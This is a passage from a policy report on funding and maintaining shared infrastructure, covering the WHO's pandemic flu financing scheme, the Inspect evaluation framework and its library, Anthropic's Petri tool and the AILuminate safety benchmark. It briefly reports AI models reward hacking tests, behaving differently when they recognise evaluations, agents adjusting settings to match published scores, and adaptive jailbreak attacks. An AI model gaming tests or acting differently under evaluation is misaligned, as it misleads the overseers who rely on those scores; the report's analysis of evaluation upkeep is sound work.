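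Payments now depend on seasonal vaccine sales and can reach millions of dollars for a large company, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*. If payments were strictly proportional to sales, a company with a fifth of the market would pay $5.6 million a year, though the detailed rules may differ. The Framework doesn't cover seasonal viruses, but companies sell seasonal vaccines every year and pandemic vaccines very rarely, so basing payments on seasonal sales provides a much steadier income.

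In 2012 the WHO's Executive Board allocated roughly 70% of the money to preparedness, such as better laboratories and surveillance, and 30% to a reserve to spend when a pandemic starts. On $28 million, that is about $19.6 million and $8.4 million. The WHO later extended this arrangement to February 2018, according to its *Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2017). It still divides the money between preparedness and response, and also uses some to pay the staff who run the scheme.

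Chan told the Board that the fund would buy equipment only for countries willing to build up their own capacity, according to the meeting notes in People's Health Movement's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2012). The condition was sensible, because many donated systems in other health programmes ended up with nobody to run them. Of the 64 CDC-supported countries that the CDC study examined, 31 had received money from the fund for at least one year between 2013 and 2021.

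### What the companies can influence

Companies had a say in how to divide the bill, but they have much less say in how the WHO spends the money. The head of the WHO decides on spending with advice from an Advisory Group, which has three members from each of the WHO's six regions. Members can serve at most two three-year terms and must act as independent experts. The group may consult the drug industry, but the industry has no seat on it. A separate panel of technical experts reviews the projects every two years.

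In practice the advisory group seems to operate independently of companies. At its two-day meeting in October 2015, companies and other outsiders attended for one morning and heard updates from WHO staff, according to WHO's *Meeting of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework Advisory Group, 15-16 October 2015* (2015). *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that companies can comment on draft spending plans but feel that the WHO gives their comments too little weight. This is modest evidence that companies do not control the spending.

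The rule on the collaborating centres' funding probably protects the science more than the Advisory Group does. A vaccine maker would benefit if the WHO recommended a strain that grew well in its factories, but it can't threaten the centres' budgets to get that recommendation, because they can't use company money for their core work. Flu companies also need accurate surveillance to make a vaccine that works. An AI developer paying for the evaluation of its own model, as some people have proposed, might instead prefer a lenient evaluator.

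Keeping the companies at a distance has a drawback, because the WHO relies on their willingness to pay. In January 2013, the IFPMA called broad consultation key to the fund's impact and sustainability (IFPMA, 2013). This statement is partly lobbying, but a company that feels ignored may well be slower to pay.

### Whether the companies pay

The Framework says that companies "will make" the contribution, but its financing section sets no penalty for refusing. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* describes the payments as not obligatory and says most manufacturers make them. The WHO can't easily withhold vaccine viruses from those that don't pay, because its laboratories must offer the viruses to manufacturers without preference.

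The published totals give only a rough idea of the arrears. *COVID-19*, an article on the WHO's part in controlling pandemics, reports that the WHO's partners had contributed $198 million by 2020. Full payment would have been $196 million for 2012 to 2018, or $224 million with 2019 included. So the companies had paid between 88% and all of what the scheme expected, depending on which year the total runs to. Either result is good for a payment that nobody can enforce. The money is probably easier to collect because there are few companies, they know one another, and each wants its competitors to pay too.

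Companies can also check how the WHO uses the money. The WHO publishes technical and financial progress reports four times per two-year budget period, according to its *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025). In 2017 member countries asked for an external audit, and IFPMA welcomed this as an added incentive to contribute in its *WHO WHA 70 item 12.5 Review of the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*. In 2018 the auditor broadly approved of the WHO's management and made some recommendations, which the WHO accepted.

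A broader review by eight experts in 2016 found that the basic bargain was still sound. But WHO's *Background to decision WHA70(10)8(b)* quotes the review's warning that countries urgently needed to decide whether to include seasonal flu and how to treat genetic sequence data. Sequence data matters because a company may be able to design a vaccine from a published sequence without receiving the virus. The supply contracts cover physical material, so such a company could avoid promising any vaccine. The 2026 questionnaire counts using sequence data as using the network, which closes the gap for the cash payment but not for the contracts.

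### A fixed sum and a weaker WHO

The $28 million has barely changed since the scheme began, although under the Framework the contribution is supposed to change with the running costs. By 2018 People's Health Movement was citing an estimate of $122 million for those costs and calling for an update. On that estimate, the companies were paying about 23% of the running costs instead of 50%, which would have been $61 million. The two cost estimates may not cover the same things, and People's Health Movement was campaigning for higher payments. Even so, a difference this large suggests that linking the contribution to costs achieves little if nobody has to recalculate it. An automatic adjustment every few years would have spared the WHO having to ask the companies for more.

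The scheme is also limited to flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, so makers of Covid vaccines owed nothing under it for those vaccines.

The scheme depends heavily on the WHO, which collects the money, appoints the Advisory Group and employs the staff who run it. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. The WHO Foundation's *Reflections on the World Health Assembly 2025* attributes the WHO's funding shortfall to this withdrawal, the cuts at USAID and lower contributions from other countries. WHO members agreed to raise their contributions by 20% for 2026 and 2027.

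The withdrawal did not directly remove the industry money, because companies pay it and the questionnaire makes no exception for American ones. The laboratories are more exposed to the withdrawal, because the CDC hosts a collaborating centre in Atlanta and has paid for much of the surveillance in other countries. In June 2026 the WHO listed seven collaborating centres, the same number as in January 2022, so the network doesn't appear to have lost one. But a centre can stay on the list while receiving fewer viruses or sharing less, so the effect on the flow of samples is unclear.

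### The unfinished annex for other diseases

The WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but left the rules on sharing samples and benefits for an annex. They did not finish the annex by the next annual assembly, and on 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two proposals that negotiators discussed that July, one from the African countries and one from the European Union. Both would use a laboratory network coordinated by the WHO, existing sequence databases and legally binding contracts. The proposals differ on who should hold the samples and data, and on when a company's obligations should begin.

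The contracts are also in dispute. More than 80 countries had submitted draft standard contracts by December 2025. Negotiators were still debating whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms. Setting only minimum terms is more flexible, but it would leave a financially weakened WHO to bargain with large manufacturers one by one later.

September talks on the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) brought positions closer but did not reach consensus, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The draft still had a note on whether to exclude flu viruses, which already have their own scheme. In early November, the French global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026).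 Later that month, the countries reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

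## Inspect and its library of AI evaluations

Flu laboratories support a decision made twice a year, and the companies that need it share the cost. Inspect also serves recurring decisions, because governments and outside evaluators use it to test new AI models, sometimes before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released this software framework as open-source code in May 2024, runs many of its own tests on it, and employs engineers to work on it. Inspect Evals, the separate library of ready-made tests, has been in a weaker position. Outside contractors maintained it, and in September 2025 their latest contract paid for fewer than half the staff they had asked for.

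### How Inspect works and who looks after it

To test how well a model can hack, a researcher using Inspect supplies a dataset of puzzles with their answers, and a "solver" that sets how the model works on them, for instance by typing commands and reading the results. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so the model can't damage anything outside it. A "scorer" then checks the model's answers. Inspect logs every step, so the researcher can see afterwards whether the model failed because the puzzle was too hard or because a tool was broken. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect can also run complete agents built by other organisations, such as Claude Code.

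Building all this takes a small organisation months, which is one reason Apollo Research gave up its own framework. Apollo tests AI models for deception, among other things, and had run tens of thousands of samples on software it wrote itself. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the organisation explains why it switched after a three-month trial. It had found it painful to convert its tests into the formats its partners used, and it expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would struggle to build alone. But by switching, it faced weeks of migration, new bugs and less say over design. For example, its own framework had put more emphasis on type safety, which catches some programming errors before the code runs.

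METR has also built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a member of METR's technical staff calls Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

Apollo Research's decision depended heavily on trust in particular people. Apollo expected the Inspect team, which JJ Allaire led at UK AISI, to maintain the software "for at least a few years". This was largely because the team answered hard questions within hours and often added a feature by the next morning, although nobody had promised that this support would continue. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that now develops Inspect with the institute. His move doesn't seem to have hurt the software. More than 240 people have contributed to its code, and a UK AISI job advert, *Software Engineer*, lists Inspect among the projects of the institute's platform teams.

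UK AISI uses Inspect for its own work, as ministries do with DHIS2, and would notice a breakdown at once. But the institute depends on government money, and a change in government priorities would affect everyone who had switched to Inspect. The code has an MIT licence, according to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224*, so Apollo or METR could legally maintain it themselves, but they would have to hire the engineers they had avoided needing by switching.

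### The work behind each test

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 with a handful of examples and had more than 120 evaluations two years later, according to its *About the Register*. UK AISI gives a figure of more than 200, which probably counts separate tasks, since one evaluation can contain several. UK AISI created the library with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute in Canada. At the launch, it explained that organisations running evaluations lacked shared standards of measurement.

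Arcadia Impact names UK AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the library's users. Besides using the library to measure what models can do, staff may, for instance, run a familiar test on a new model to check that they have set up their systems correctly, or to make sense of a surprising result elsewhere. A fault in the familiar test can then mislead them about any result they compare with it.

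Most of the evaluations start as research code written for a single paper. In the five-week volunteer cohorts that Abbas and colleagues describe, one project manager oversees five to ten engineers who convert, or "port", this code to Inspect. Each volunteer first writes a plan covering the evaluation's scope, method and scoring, and the manager and another volunteer review it. The volunteers then write the code, check one another's work in pairs, and submit the code with a report on the results.

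Checking that a ported test matches the published score to within 5% is hard because full runs can be expensive. Contributors often run only a random part of the test, costing at most $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the data. If a volunteer runs 50 questions from a 500-question test with a published score of 70%, even a perfect port will miss that score by more than five percentage points about four times in ten, by chance. A faulty port can also pass by chance. The problem is worse for tests of AI agents, which often have few tasks, and a model may complete none of them. Somebody then has to read the logs to find out whether the tasks were too hard or the port was broken.

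The outside software that tests rely on also keeps changing after they are added to the library. Some evaluations stopped working when a software package from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, moved to version 4.0.0. Other updates can alter a test without anyone noticing.

Arcadia Impact received detailed feedback from eight staff at UK AISI and CAISI in September 2025. The problems it heard about included badly configured tools and undetected reward hacking, in which a model earns points by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Users who didn't trust the library were repeating the quality checks themselves, and a shared library is much less useful if every user has to do that.

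### The shortfall of September 2025

Arcadia Impact had maintained the library under contract to UK AISI since January 2025 and had delivered about £110,000 of work by September. By then the library held more than 90 evaluations, and a growing number of users and contributors were submitting bug reports and proposed changes. Arcadia asked to expand from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but the new contract, worth £53,000 for September to November, paid for 1.2. Arcadia attributed the cut to budget constraints and to a new requirement to take 20% VAT, Britain's sales tax, out of the total.

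The maintainers aimed to respond to a proposed code change within three days and to any follow-up within 24 hours. They aimed to respond to a bug report within three days, usually with a fix. They calculated from past data that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering, and they expected to have fewer than 45. Arcadia didn't give the period, but it is almost certainly a week, because 1.2 posts at 37.5 hours a week come to exactly 45 hours and Arcadia also listed its engineers' hours by the week.

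On that reading, the library needed about 1.8 posts to provide the minimum service, and the contract covered two-thirds of that. The earlier 1.5 posts would have supplied only 56 hours, so the library was probably understaffed before the cut too. Arcadia Impact had often paid contractors from its own budget to make up the shortfall. Three posts would have supplied about 112 hours, leaving roughly 40% of that time for management, urgent requests and work to prevent faults.

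Arcadia asked for a $50,000 bridge grant (about £37,000), which would bring the three-month budget to £90,000 and pay for all three posts. Oddly, the £37,000 would add 1.8 posts, when £53,000 had funded only 1.2. VAT may explain part of the difference, since deducting it from the £53,000 would leave about £44,000 for staff. Arcadia may also have counted some management costs only once.

£90,000 a quarter is £360,000 a year, or a little under half a million dollars. That is about 0.14% of the $351 million Coefficient Giving put into technical AI safety and related work in 2025, according to Manifund's figures.

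Without the grant, Arcadia expected to cut either its engineers, which would have nearly stopped code reviews and bug fixes, or the managers who decide what the engineers should fix first. The $50,000 came through Manifund's regrantors, individuals who each have a budget of donors' money to give away. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research and so had an interest as a user, gave $10,000. He thought the library was valuable enough for a large funder to give it hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, who noted that evaluations weren't his field, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

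Individual contributors have had the same difficulty. Duong, a software engineer, spent seven months improving Inspect and its library. The maintainers accepted 56 of his code changes, and Meridian Labs based two of its software packages on his work. Hobbhahn provided two grants of $10,000 each, but Duong worked unpaid for five of the seven months while he looked for long-term funding. He estimated that a job in industry would have paid about $15,000 a month, so he gave up about $85,000 after counting the grants. The field got good work for little money, but few people can afford to work on these terms for long.

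### From a library to a register

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it, and the maintainers list the evaluation in a public register. Evaluations already in the library stay there. Inspect Evals says its maintainers found that preserving quality and compatibility in a single package "was not sustainable".

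Part of the trouble was that two evaluations may need different versions of the same outside package, and a library that installs everything together can't easily satisfy both. Under the register, users install each evaluation separately, so an update to one can't break another. The other difficulty was quality control, because thorough checks put contributors off, but without them users couldn't tell which evaluations to trust. Most checks now give users information about an evaluation without blocking it. Authors must meet only four technical requirements, including fixing the exact version of any outside data their evaluation uses. This should prevent some of the silent changes in scores.

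These are good reasons, and other open-source projects have made the same move. Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, also began with a single collection that grew too large. But the register leaves upkeep to the authors, many of whom are researchers whose grants pay for a paper and then end. Arcadia's argument for the library in 2025 was that people would otherwise have to rely on unmaintained research code. The register makes such code easier to find and install but doesn't give anyone time to maintain it.

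Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the library, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the page for the 23 November release. Jay Bailey, the library's head of technology, had mentioned a restructuring while Arcadia still held the contract. The release page does not list a funder, so it is unclear whether the larger funder that Hobbhahn and Nanda wanted has appeared.

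The library outlasted its bridge grant, and its maintainers are busy. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) came out on 25 September, and the library reached version 0.30.0 within two months. However, the maintainers now accept code changes only from people they have approved in advance. Others can report faults and upload the logs that show them. The project once recruited volunteers in cohorts, but its maintainers seem to have decided that they can't review everyone's work.

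### Petri and the tools at Meridian Labs

Anthropic had enough money to maintain its own testing tool, Petri, but had a credibility problem. It launched Petri in October 2025 to look for traits such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One AI model, the auditor, simulates a situation for the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

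When a company controls the tests of its own products, people may distrust the results even if the tests are fair. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that the tool would be independent of any AI company and others would see its results as neutral. Anthropic compared this to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri is now a joint project of Meridian and UK AISI's Red Team.

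The gift made Meridian responsible for the code, but Anthropic announced no money with it and did not say who funds Meridian. Funding matters for neutrality as well as survival. Anthropic described no rule for Meridian like the one that bars company money from the flu laboratories' core work. If AI companies pay most of Meridian's costs, Petri is less independent than the change of owner suggests.

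Meridian will need researchers as well as maintainers for Petri, because keeping up with models that recognise tests takes research. Models can often work out from artificial details that they are being tested, and they may then behave differently from usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released three months after the original, added 70 scenarios and new ways to make the tests more realistic. Version 3.0, released with the handover, has an add-on called Dish that can run a test with the model's real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and real scaffolding.

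Meridian is now involved in Inspect, Petri and a related tool called Scout. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection of evaluations can become a single point of failure, and that a mistake in it can spread through the whole field. Cybench, a hacking test, illustrates the risk. Michael Schmatz of UK AISI says, in a statement included in Arcadia Impact's grant application, that CAISI based its version of the test on the one in Inspect Evals. An error in the shared code could give the British and American institutes the same wrong score, and each could take the other's result as confirmation.

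Having many users also helps expose errors, and another of the institute's engineers says bug reports from the library's users have guided the development of Inspect. A shared tool is probably still safer than a dozen private ones that few people have tested. For the most important tests, though, it would be worth paying someone to write a second version from scratch and compare the scores.

### Whether AI agents make upkeep cheap

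In 2025, Arcadia was short 23 engineering hours a week. AI coding agents can now write and repair a great deal of software with little help, so better agents may seem to have already solved a shortage of that size.

The maintainers' own practice partly supports this. They encourage contributors to use agents and publish ready-made instructions for them, and an AI model does the first review of each code change. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, which the maintainers wrote for new submissions, lists checks that an agent can carry out by reading the code, covering code quality, automated tests, documentation and credit for borrowed code. Agents also help to check the transcripts of test runs for errors. The checklist advises against doing all this without agents. Abbas and colleagues hoped in 2025 to automate this kind of tedious work.

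Agents should also be good at fixing broken dependencies, because an agent can try a fix, rerun the test and see whether it still crashes. Some of these problems remain, however. In the November 2026 release, SciKnowEval, an evaluation of scientific knowledge, doesn't run on the two newest versions of Python that the library supports, because the library installs a required package only on older versions. The maintainers may have decided that too few people need a fix, since users can still run the evaluation on an older version.

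It is much harder to tell whether a test that runs is measuring the right thing. The checklist has separate sections on whether an evaluation's name matches what it tests, whether its data are sound, and whether its scoring rewards real success. An agent can help with these questions, but it may not know what the original researchers intended. An agent told to match a published score might also adjust the settings until the numbers agreed, without fixing the real fault. The checklist required a human maintainer to be satisfied that the code was correct before a new evaluation could join the library.

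The maintainers still think that people and agents do better together than either alone. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires a person to review and test all agent-written code before submitting it. The maintainers base this on their experience with current agents and make no prediction about later ones, so they may relax the rule as agents improve.

Agents also create work for maintainers, because anyone can now produce a plausible code change in minutes. AutoGPT, a popular open-source project, had around 150 proposed changes waiting in May 2026, many by agents, according to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. The maintainers of webpack, a widely used tool for building websites, require a human in the loop for AI-written contributions because reviewing them takes so much time. Inspect Evals may have restricted code changes to approved contributors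 for the same reason, although its request for logs suggests the maintainers mainly want evidence of what went wrong.

The agents' instructions need upkeep too. Jay Bailey wrote that work on agents had taken up most of his time that quarter. This work could be very useful if hundreds of evaluations use the same instructions, but it occupied one of the people best able to judge whether a test was sound.

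Nobody can estimate the saving well until the maintainers repeat Arcadia's calculation of the hours they need. Agents have probably made writing code and routine checking much cheaper, and expert review only somewhat cheaper. A funder might now get the service Arcadia wanted in 2025 by funding fewer than three posts, but it would still have to pay someone who can recognise a wrong score even when the code runs without errors.

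## Keeping AI safety benchmarks valid, with AILuminate as the example

A benchmark can give misleading scores even if its code has no bugs, because the models it tests and the ways people misuse them keep changing. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, has planned for this more carefully than most. It keeps the official test questions secret, holds others in reserve, and in April 2026 announced a system for replacing questions that are no longer useful. Companies, rather than charitable donors, pay most of the consortium's costs, but some of them also make the models that AILuminate grades.

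### How a working benchmark loses its value

Saturation is the easiest problem to measure. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if it scored 0.7 or higher on the index e^(−R²), and 29 of 60 benchmarks did. R is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the gap's statistical noise. The index equals 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise.

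If the best model gets 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best gets 90%, the usual formula gives noise of about two percentage points and an index just under 0.4. But Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. This test would then count as having 20 questions, which raises the noise to nine points and the index to 0.95. When they tried the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although most moved only to a neighbouring band and the ranking changed little. Their ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

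Benchmarks often saturate early. By the same measure, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. The difference was not statistically significant.

Contamination is harder to detect, because few developers publish their training data. In a safety test, a model that was trained on the questions may learn to refuse those particular requests while still answering similar ones. Test designers can try to prevent this by hiding the questions. Akhtar and colleagues found that hidden tests were about as saturated as public ones, but this is weak evidence against secrecy, because they compared only four hidden tests with 56 public ones, and models can also saturate a hidden test by getting better at the task.

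Errors in the answer key also limit what a benchmark can measure. If 5% of the answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that scores much higher has probably been exposed to the key. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. These faults include contamination and ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers.

The threats that safety benchmarks test for also change. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploratory study in which the company PRISM Eval automatically adjusted its attacks on a model in response to the results. The attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. A fixed list of harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would withstand a persistent attacker.

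Few benchmark authors prepare for these problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 benchmarks on their precautions against 57 possible failures. On longevity, half scored 5 or less out of 100, including six that scored zero. AILuminate came first with 75, a private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to academic norms, because researchers publish their data so that others can reproduce the results, and developers can then train on that data.

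These scores measure precautions, not how long a benchmark stayed useful. They are also only indirect evidence of how many benchmarks teams maintain, since a team could keep correcting a public test and still score badly. MLCommons calls the scoring scheme independent, but six of the scheme's eleven authors also helped write the AILuminate paper. AILuminate's lead is so large that bias probably doesn't explain all of it, but its score of 75 is best read as a description of its design.

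### What AILuminate tests and how it grades

MLCommons released AILuminate on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a single harmful prompt. The prompts cover 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction and privacy. Some imitate a user who asks directly, and others imitate one who uses a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

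The first version of AILuminate has 24,000 prompts. Half are a practice set for developers, and the other half are the official test, with 1,000 prompts for each hazard. A group of AI models judges the answers, and people check a small sample.

AILuminate's grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system. MLCommons takes the two safest models that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. A chatbot gets "Very Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is no more than half the reference's, "Good" if it is up to one and a half times the reference's, "Fair" if it is up to three times, and "Poor" if it is higher. "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of 0.1% or less, which is 12 unsafe answers in 12,000.

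If the reference gives unsafe answers 4% of the time, a chatbot with a rate of 1.5% is graded "Very Good". If better small models later bring the reference down to 2%, the same chatbot is graded "Good". The standard rises without anyone rewriting the scale, but a grade shows how a chatbot compares with its contemporaries, not whether it is safe enough to use.

AILuminate would grade a chatbot "Excellent" if it refused every request, though MLCommons expects few developers to build one. The AI judges also make mistakes, mostly by marking safe answers as unsafe, and Ghosh and colleagues say the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. The judges make the same kind of mistake on the reference system, so comparing a chatbot with that system cancels out part of the error.

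MLCommons keeps both the official prompts and the judges secret. A developer with a copy of the judges could build them into its chatbot and block every answer they would mark as unsafe. For the same reason, developers receive grades without a list of the prompts their model failed, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. Testing a model online can still expose the prompts, because they are sent to servers that its developer may control. MLCommons asks developers not to record the prompts and can ban those it catches breaking its rules.

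### Who pays and who governs

MLCommons is a nonprofit trade association, founded in 2020 by people who had been running speed tests for AI hardware and software. Its revenue grew every year, from $1.4 million in 2020 to $7.8 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association*. In 2024 it received no donations, and 96.5% of its revenue came from "program services", presumably mostly membership dues and sponsorship. It spent $8.2 million, slightly more than it took in, and ended the year with net assets equal to almost seven months of spending. These figures cover all its benchmarks, so the cost of AILuminate is unclear.

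Before an increase in June 2025, MLCommons membership cost large companies $90,000 a year and small ones $18,000, plus a joining fee equal to one year's payment, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. Academics join free. Companies and academics can vote, but governments and nonprofits can join only as non-voting observers, even if they pay the full fee.

This money is more flexible than a project grant because dues recur and no member has to approve each repair. But the companies that pay dues want something in return, and AILuminate's sponsors could have their own models included in the first published results. Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the working group behind the benchmark, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons answers that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that the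 group works openly, and that outside suppliers wrote the prompts. These protections are useful but weaker than the rule that keeps company money out of the core work of the WHO's flu laboratories.

MLCommons owns AILuminate's prompts and is responsible for maintaining the benchmark, but it relies on outside consultants for much of the expertise. Siviq, a website that republishes tax filings, lists no MLCommons employees for 2024 and $6.2 million in payments to outside consultants. Some of these consultants work nearly full time and may stay for years, but MLCommons could lose them quickly if dues fell sharply. Its income has never fallen, so nobody knows how well AILuminate would survive such a drop.

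### Replacing prompts one at a time

From the start, MLCommons kept reserve prompts that it could rotate into the official test. Its "Continuous Prompt Stewardship System", announced in April 2026, is meant to make such rotation routine. MLCommons planned to build the first parts during 2026, so the steps below describe a design with no track record yet.

MLCommons wants to start by measuring whether each prompt still separates safer systems from less safe ones, how difficult it is, whether it duplicates another prompt, and whether developers seem to have tuned their models to it. The method comes from item response theory, the statistics behind exams such as the SAT. In a common version, the chance that a system with safety level θ answers a prompt safely is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance of a safe answer rises with the system's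 safety. If a is close to zero, safe and unsafe systems do almost equally well on the prompt, so the prompt is useless for comparing them.

MLCommons replaces prompts when these measurements decline, whatever the date. It left the exact criteria for a later technical paper. After each change, it recalculates how well the whole set covers the 12 hazards, the range of difficulty and different styles of language, then orders new prompts to fill any gaps. For instance, if most of the difficult privacy prompts have been removed, the next batch has to include some.

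Contractors wrote the original prompts. MLCommons now wants staff, volunteers from member organisations, approved members of the public and hired specialists to write new ones, after each person has passed a qualification process. When the AI judges' assessment of an answer is uncertain, a qualified person will review the answer. MLCommons will also record who wrote each prompt, when and why.

A wider group of authors should produce more varied prompts, but each author knows part of the secret test. Since AI developers can be members, their employees might write questions for a test of their own products. The records would help MLCommons trace a leak afterwards. It would be safer still to bar authors from working on models that their prompts will test.

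Borrowing methods from exams also creates a problem, because those methods treat a question as wasted if everyone answers it correctly, which is the result everyone wants in a safety test. If every chatbot now refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the prompt no longer helps to rank them, but it could still show that next year's model has become less safe. Some of these prompts would be worth keeping as a separate check.

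### Linking old and new scores

In April, MLCommons did not explain how it would compare scores from before and after a change to the test. Under the original rules, each score applies to only one version of the test, and developers who advertise a result from a withdrawn version must call it obsolete. These rules prevent misleading comparisons but don't provide a way to tell whether models are becoming safer over the years.

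Exam boards solve this by keeping some questions the same from one exam to the next. Suppose MLCommons replaces 3,000 of its 12,000 official prompts because almost every chatbot now answers them safely. System A was tested before the change and System B after it. The table gives hypothetical counts of unsafe answers.

| | 9,000 kept prompts | 3,000 old prompts | 3,000 new prompts | Old test | New test |
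|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 360 | 12 | 420 | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| System B | 270 | not tested | 300 | not tested | 4.75% |

B did better than A on the prompts that both systems answered, but anyone who compared their published scores, 3.1% for A and 4.75% for B, would conclude that B was less safe. The new test is harder, so when MLCommons also runs A on the new prompts, A's rate more than doubles to 6.5%, although A hasn't changed.

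A's two results also allow a rough conversion between the tests. Its old rate was 48% of its new one, so B's 4.75% on the new test corresponds to about 2.3% on the old one. This conversion is unreliable because it relies on one system, and another might do unusually well on the new prompts. MLCommons would want to run a dozen or more systems on both versions before developers withdraw the older systems.

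Comparing results on the new and kept prompts can also reveal contamination. B gave 25% fewer unsafe answers than A on the kept prompts and 29% fewer on the new ones, so its advantage looks real. If B had done better only on the kept prompts, its developer might have trained on them. Ghosh and colleagues list this comparison among the precautions MLCommons has adopted.

### A leaderboard that closed and one that became a company

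Hugging Face instead retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models. Since 2023 it had run openly available models through a fixed set of public benchmarks and ranked them, switching to harder benchmarks in June 2024. Its staff thought that the tests were becoming obsolete and that the ranking might encourage developers to improve the wrong things. Hugging Face could have kept the leaderboard running, so the decision was more about validity than money.

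LMArena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, an academic project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. New questions arrive constantly, so the site can't run out of them as a fixed test can. Its founders turned it into a company in April 2025 to get the resources to expand, and raised $100 million the next month. That solved its funding problem, at least for a while. But investors expect a return, and AI developers are the natural customers. An answer that wins votes also isn't necessarily safe.

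When a leaderboard closes or changes owners, its old results may become hard to interpret, because the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark under different settings. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI, has built a shared format for recording results so that people can compare them. The US government's CAISI has adopted the format. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports a $63,000 grant to the coalition for Eval Cards, a public dashboard built on it.

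The grant is very small compared with MLCommons' budget, but the format could outlast many of the benchmarks whose results it records. Adoption by a government body gives the format an important user but doesn't commit that body to paying for updates. Somebody will have to revise the format as tests change, for instance to record which tools an AI agent could use.

### Whether benchmarks should last at all

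One could argue that this upkeep is a mistake because models improve so quickly that a test of this year's weaknesses may be irrelevant in two years. A famous old benchmark can also distract developers from newer risks. On this view, funders should pay a team to build a test, let everyone use it until it saturates, and then pay another team with a better idea. Project grants of one or two years suit that cycle, and they avoid creating an organisation that defends its benchmark because its income depends on it.

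This is a good argument about test items, but it doesn't apply to the ability to make new ones. Toloka, one of AILuminate's prompt suppliers, had six weeks to deliver its dataset, according to its *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. MLCommons could order more prompts at that speed because it had already agreed on hazard definitions and set up a way to review prompts. It also needed trained judges and agreements with AI companies, whose abuse-detection systems might otherwise block thousands of harmful requests. A new team on a short grant would have to rebuild much of this, and would probably have no results from older systems to link its scores to.

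Similarly, flu vaccine strains change often, but the surveillance laboratories that choose them have to stay open between seasons. Project grants are a sensible way to pay for a new batch of prompts or an untested benchmark idea, but the people who maintain the judges and rerun old models need funding that continues after a particular test ends.

A permanent team might still protect its own benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that authors decide, while designing a benchmark, when they will revise or retire it. A funder could make this a condition of core funding, and pay the team to keep testing models without tying it to any one test.

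## AI incident databases and trackers of AI progress

Monitoring is harder to restart after a year's neglect than a benchmark, which a team can usually revive with new questions. Monitoring is mainly used to compare one period with another, so a year's gap also makes the earlier records less useful, as happened when countries missed household surveys after the American aid cuts. Gaps in AI incident databases are easier to fill than gaps in those surveys, because the news reports the databases draw on mostly stay online and an editor can add missing cases later. But the count for any period then depends partly on when editors had time to look for cases.

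### What goes into an incident record

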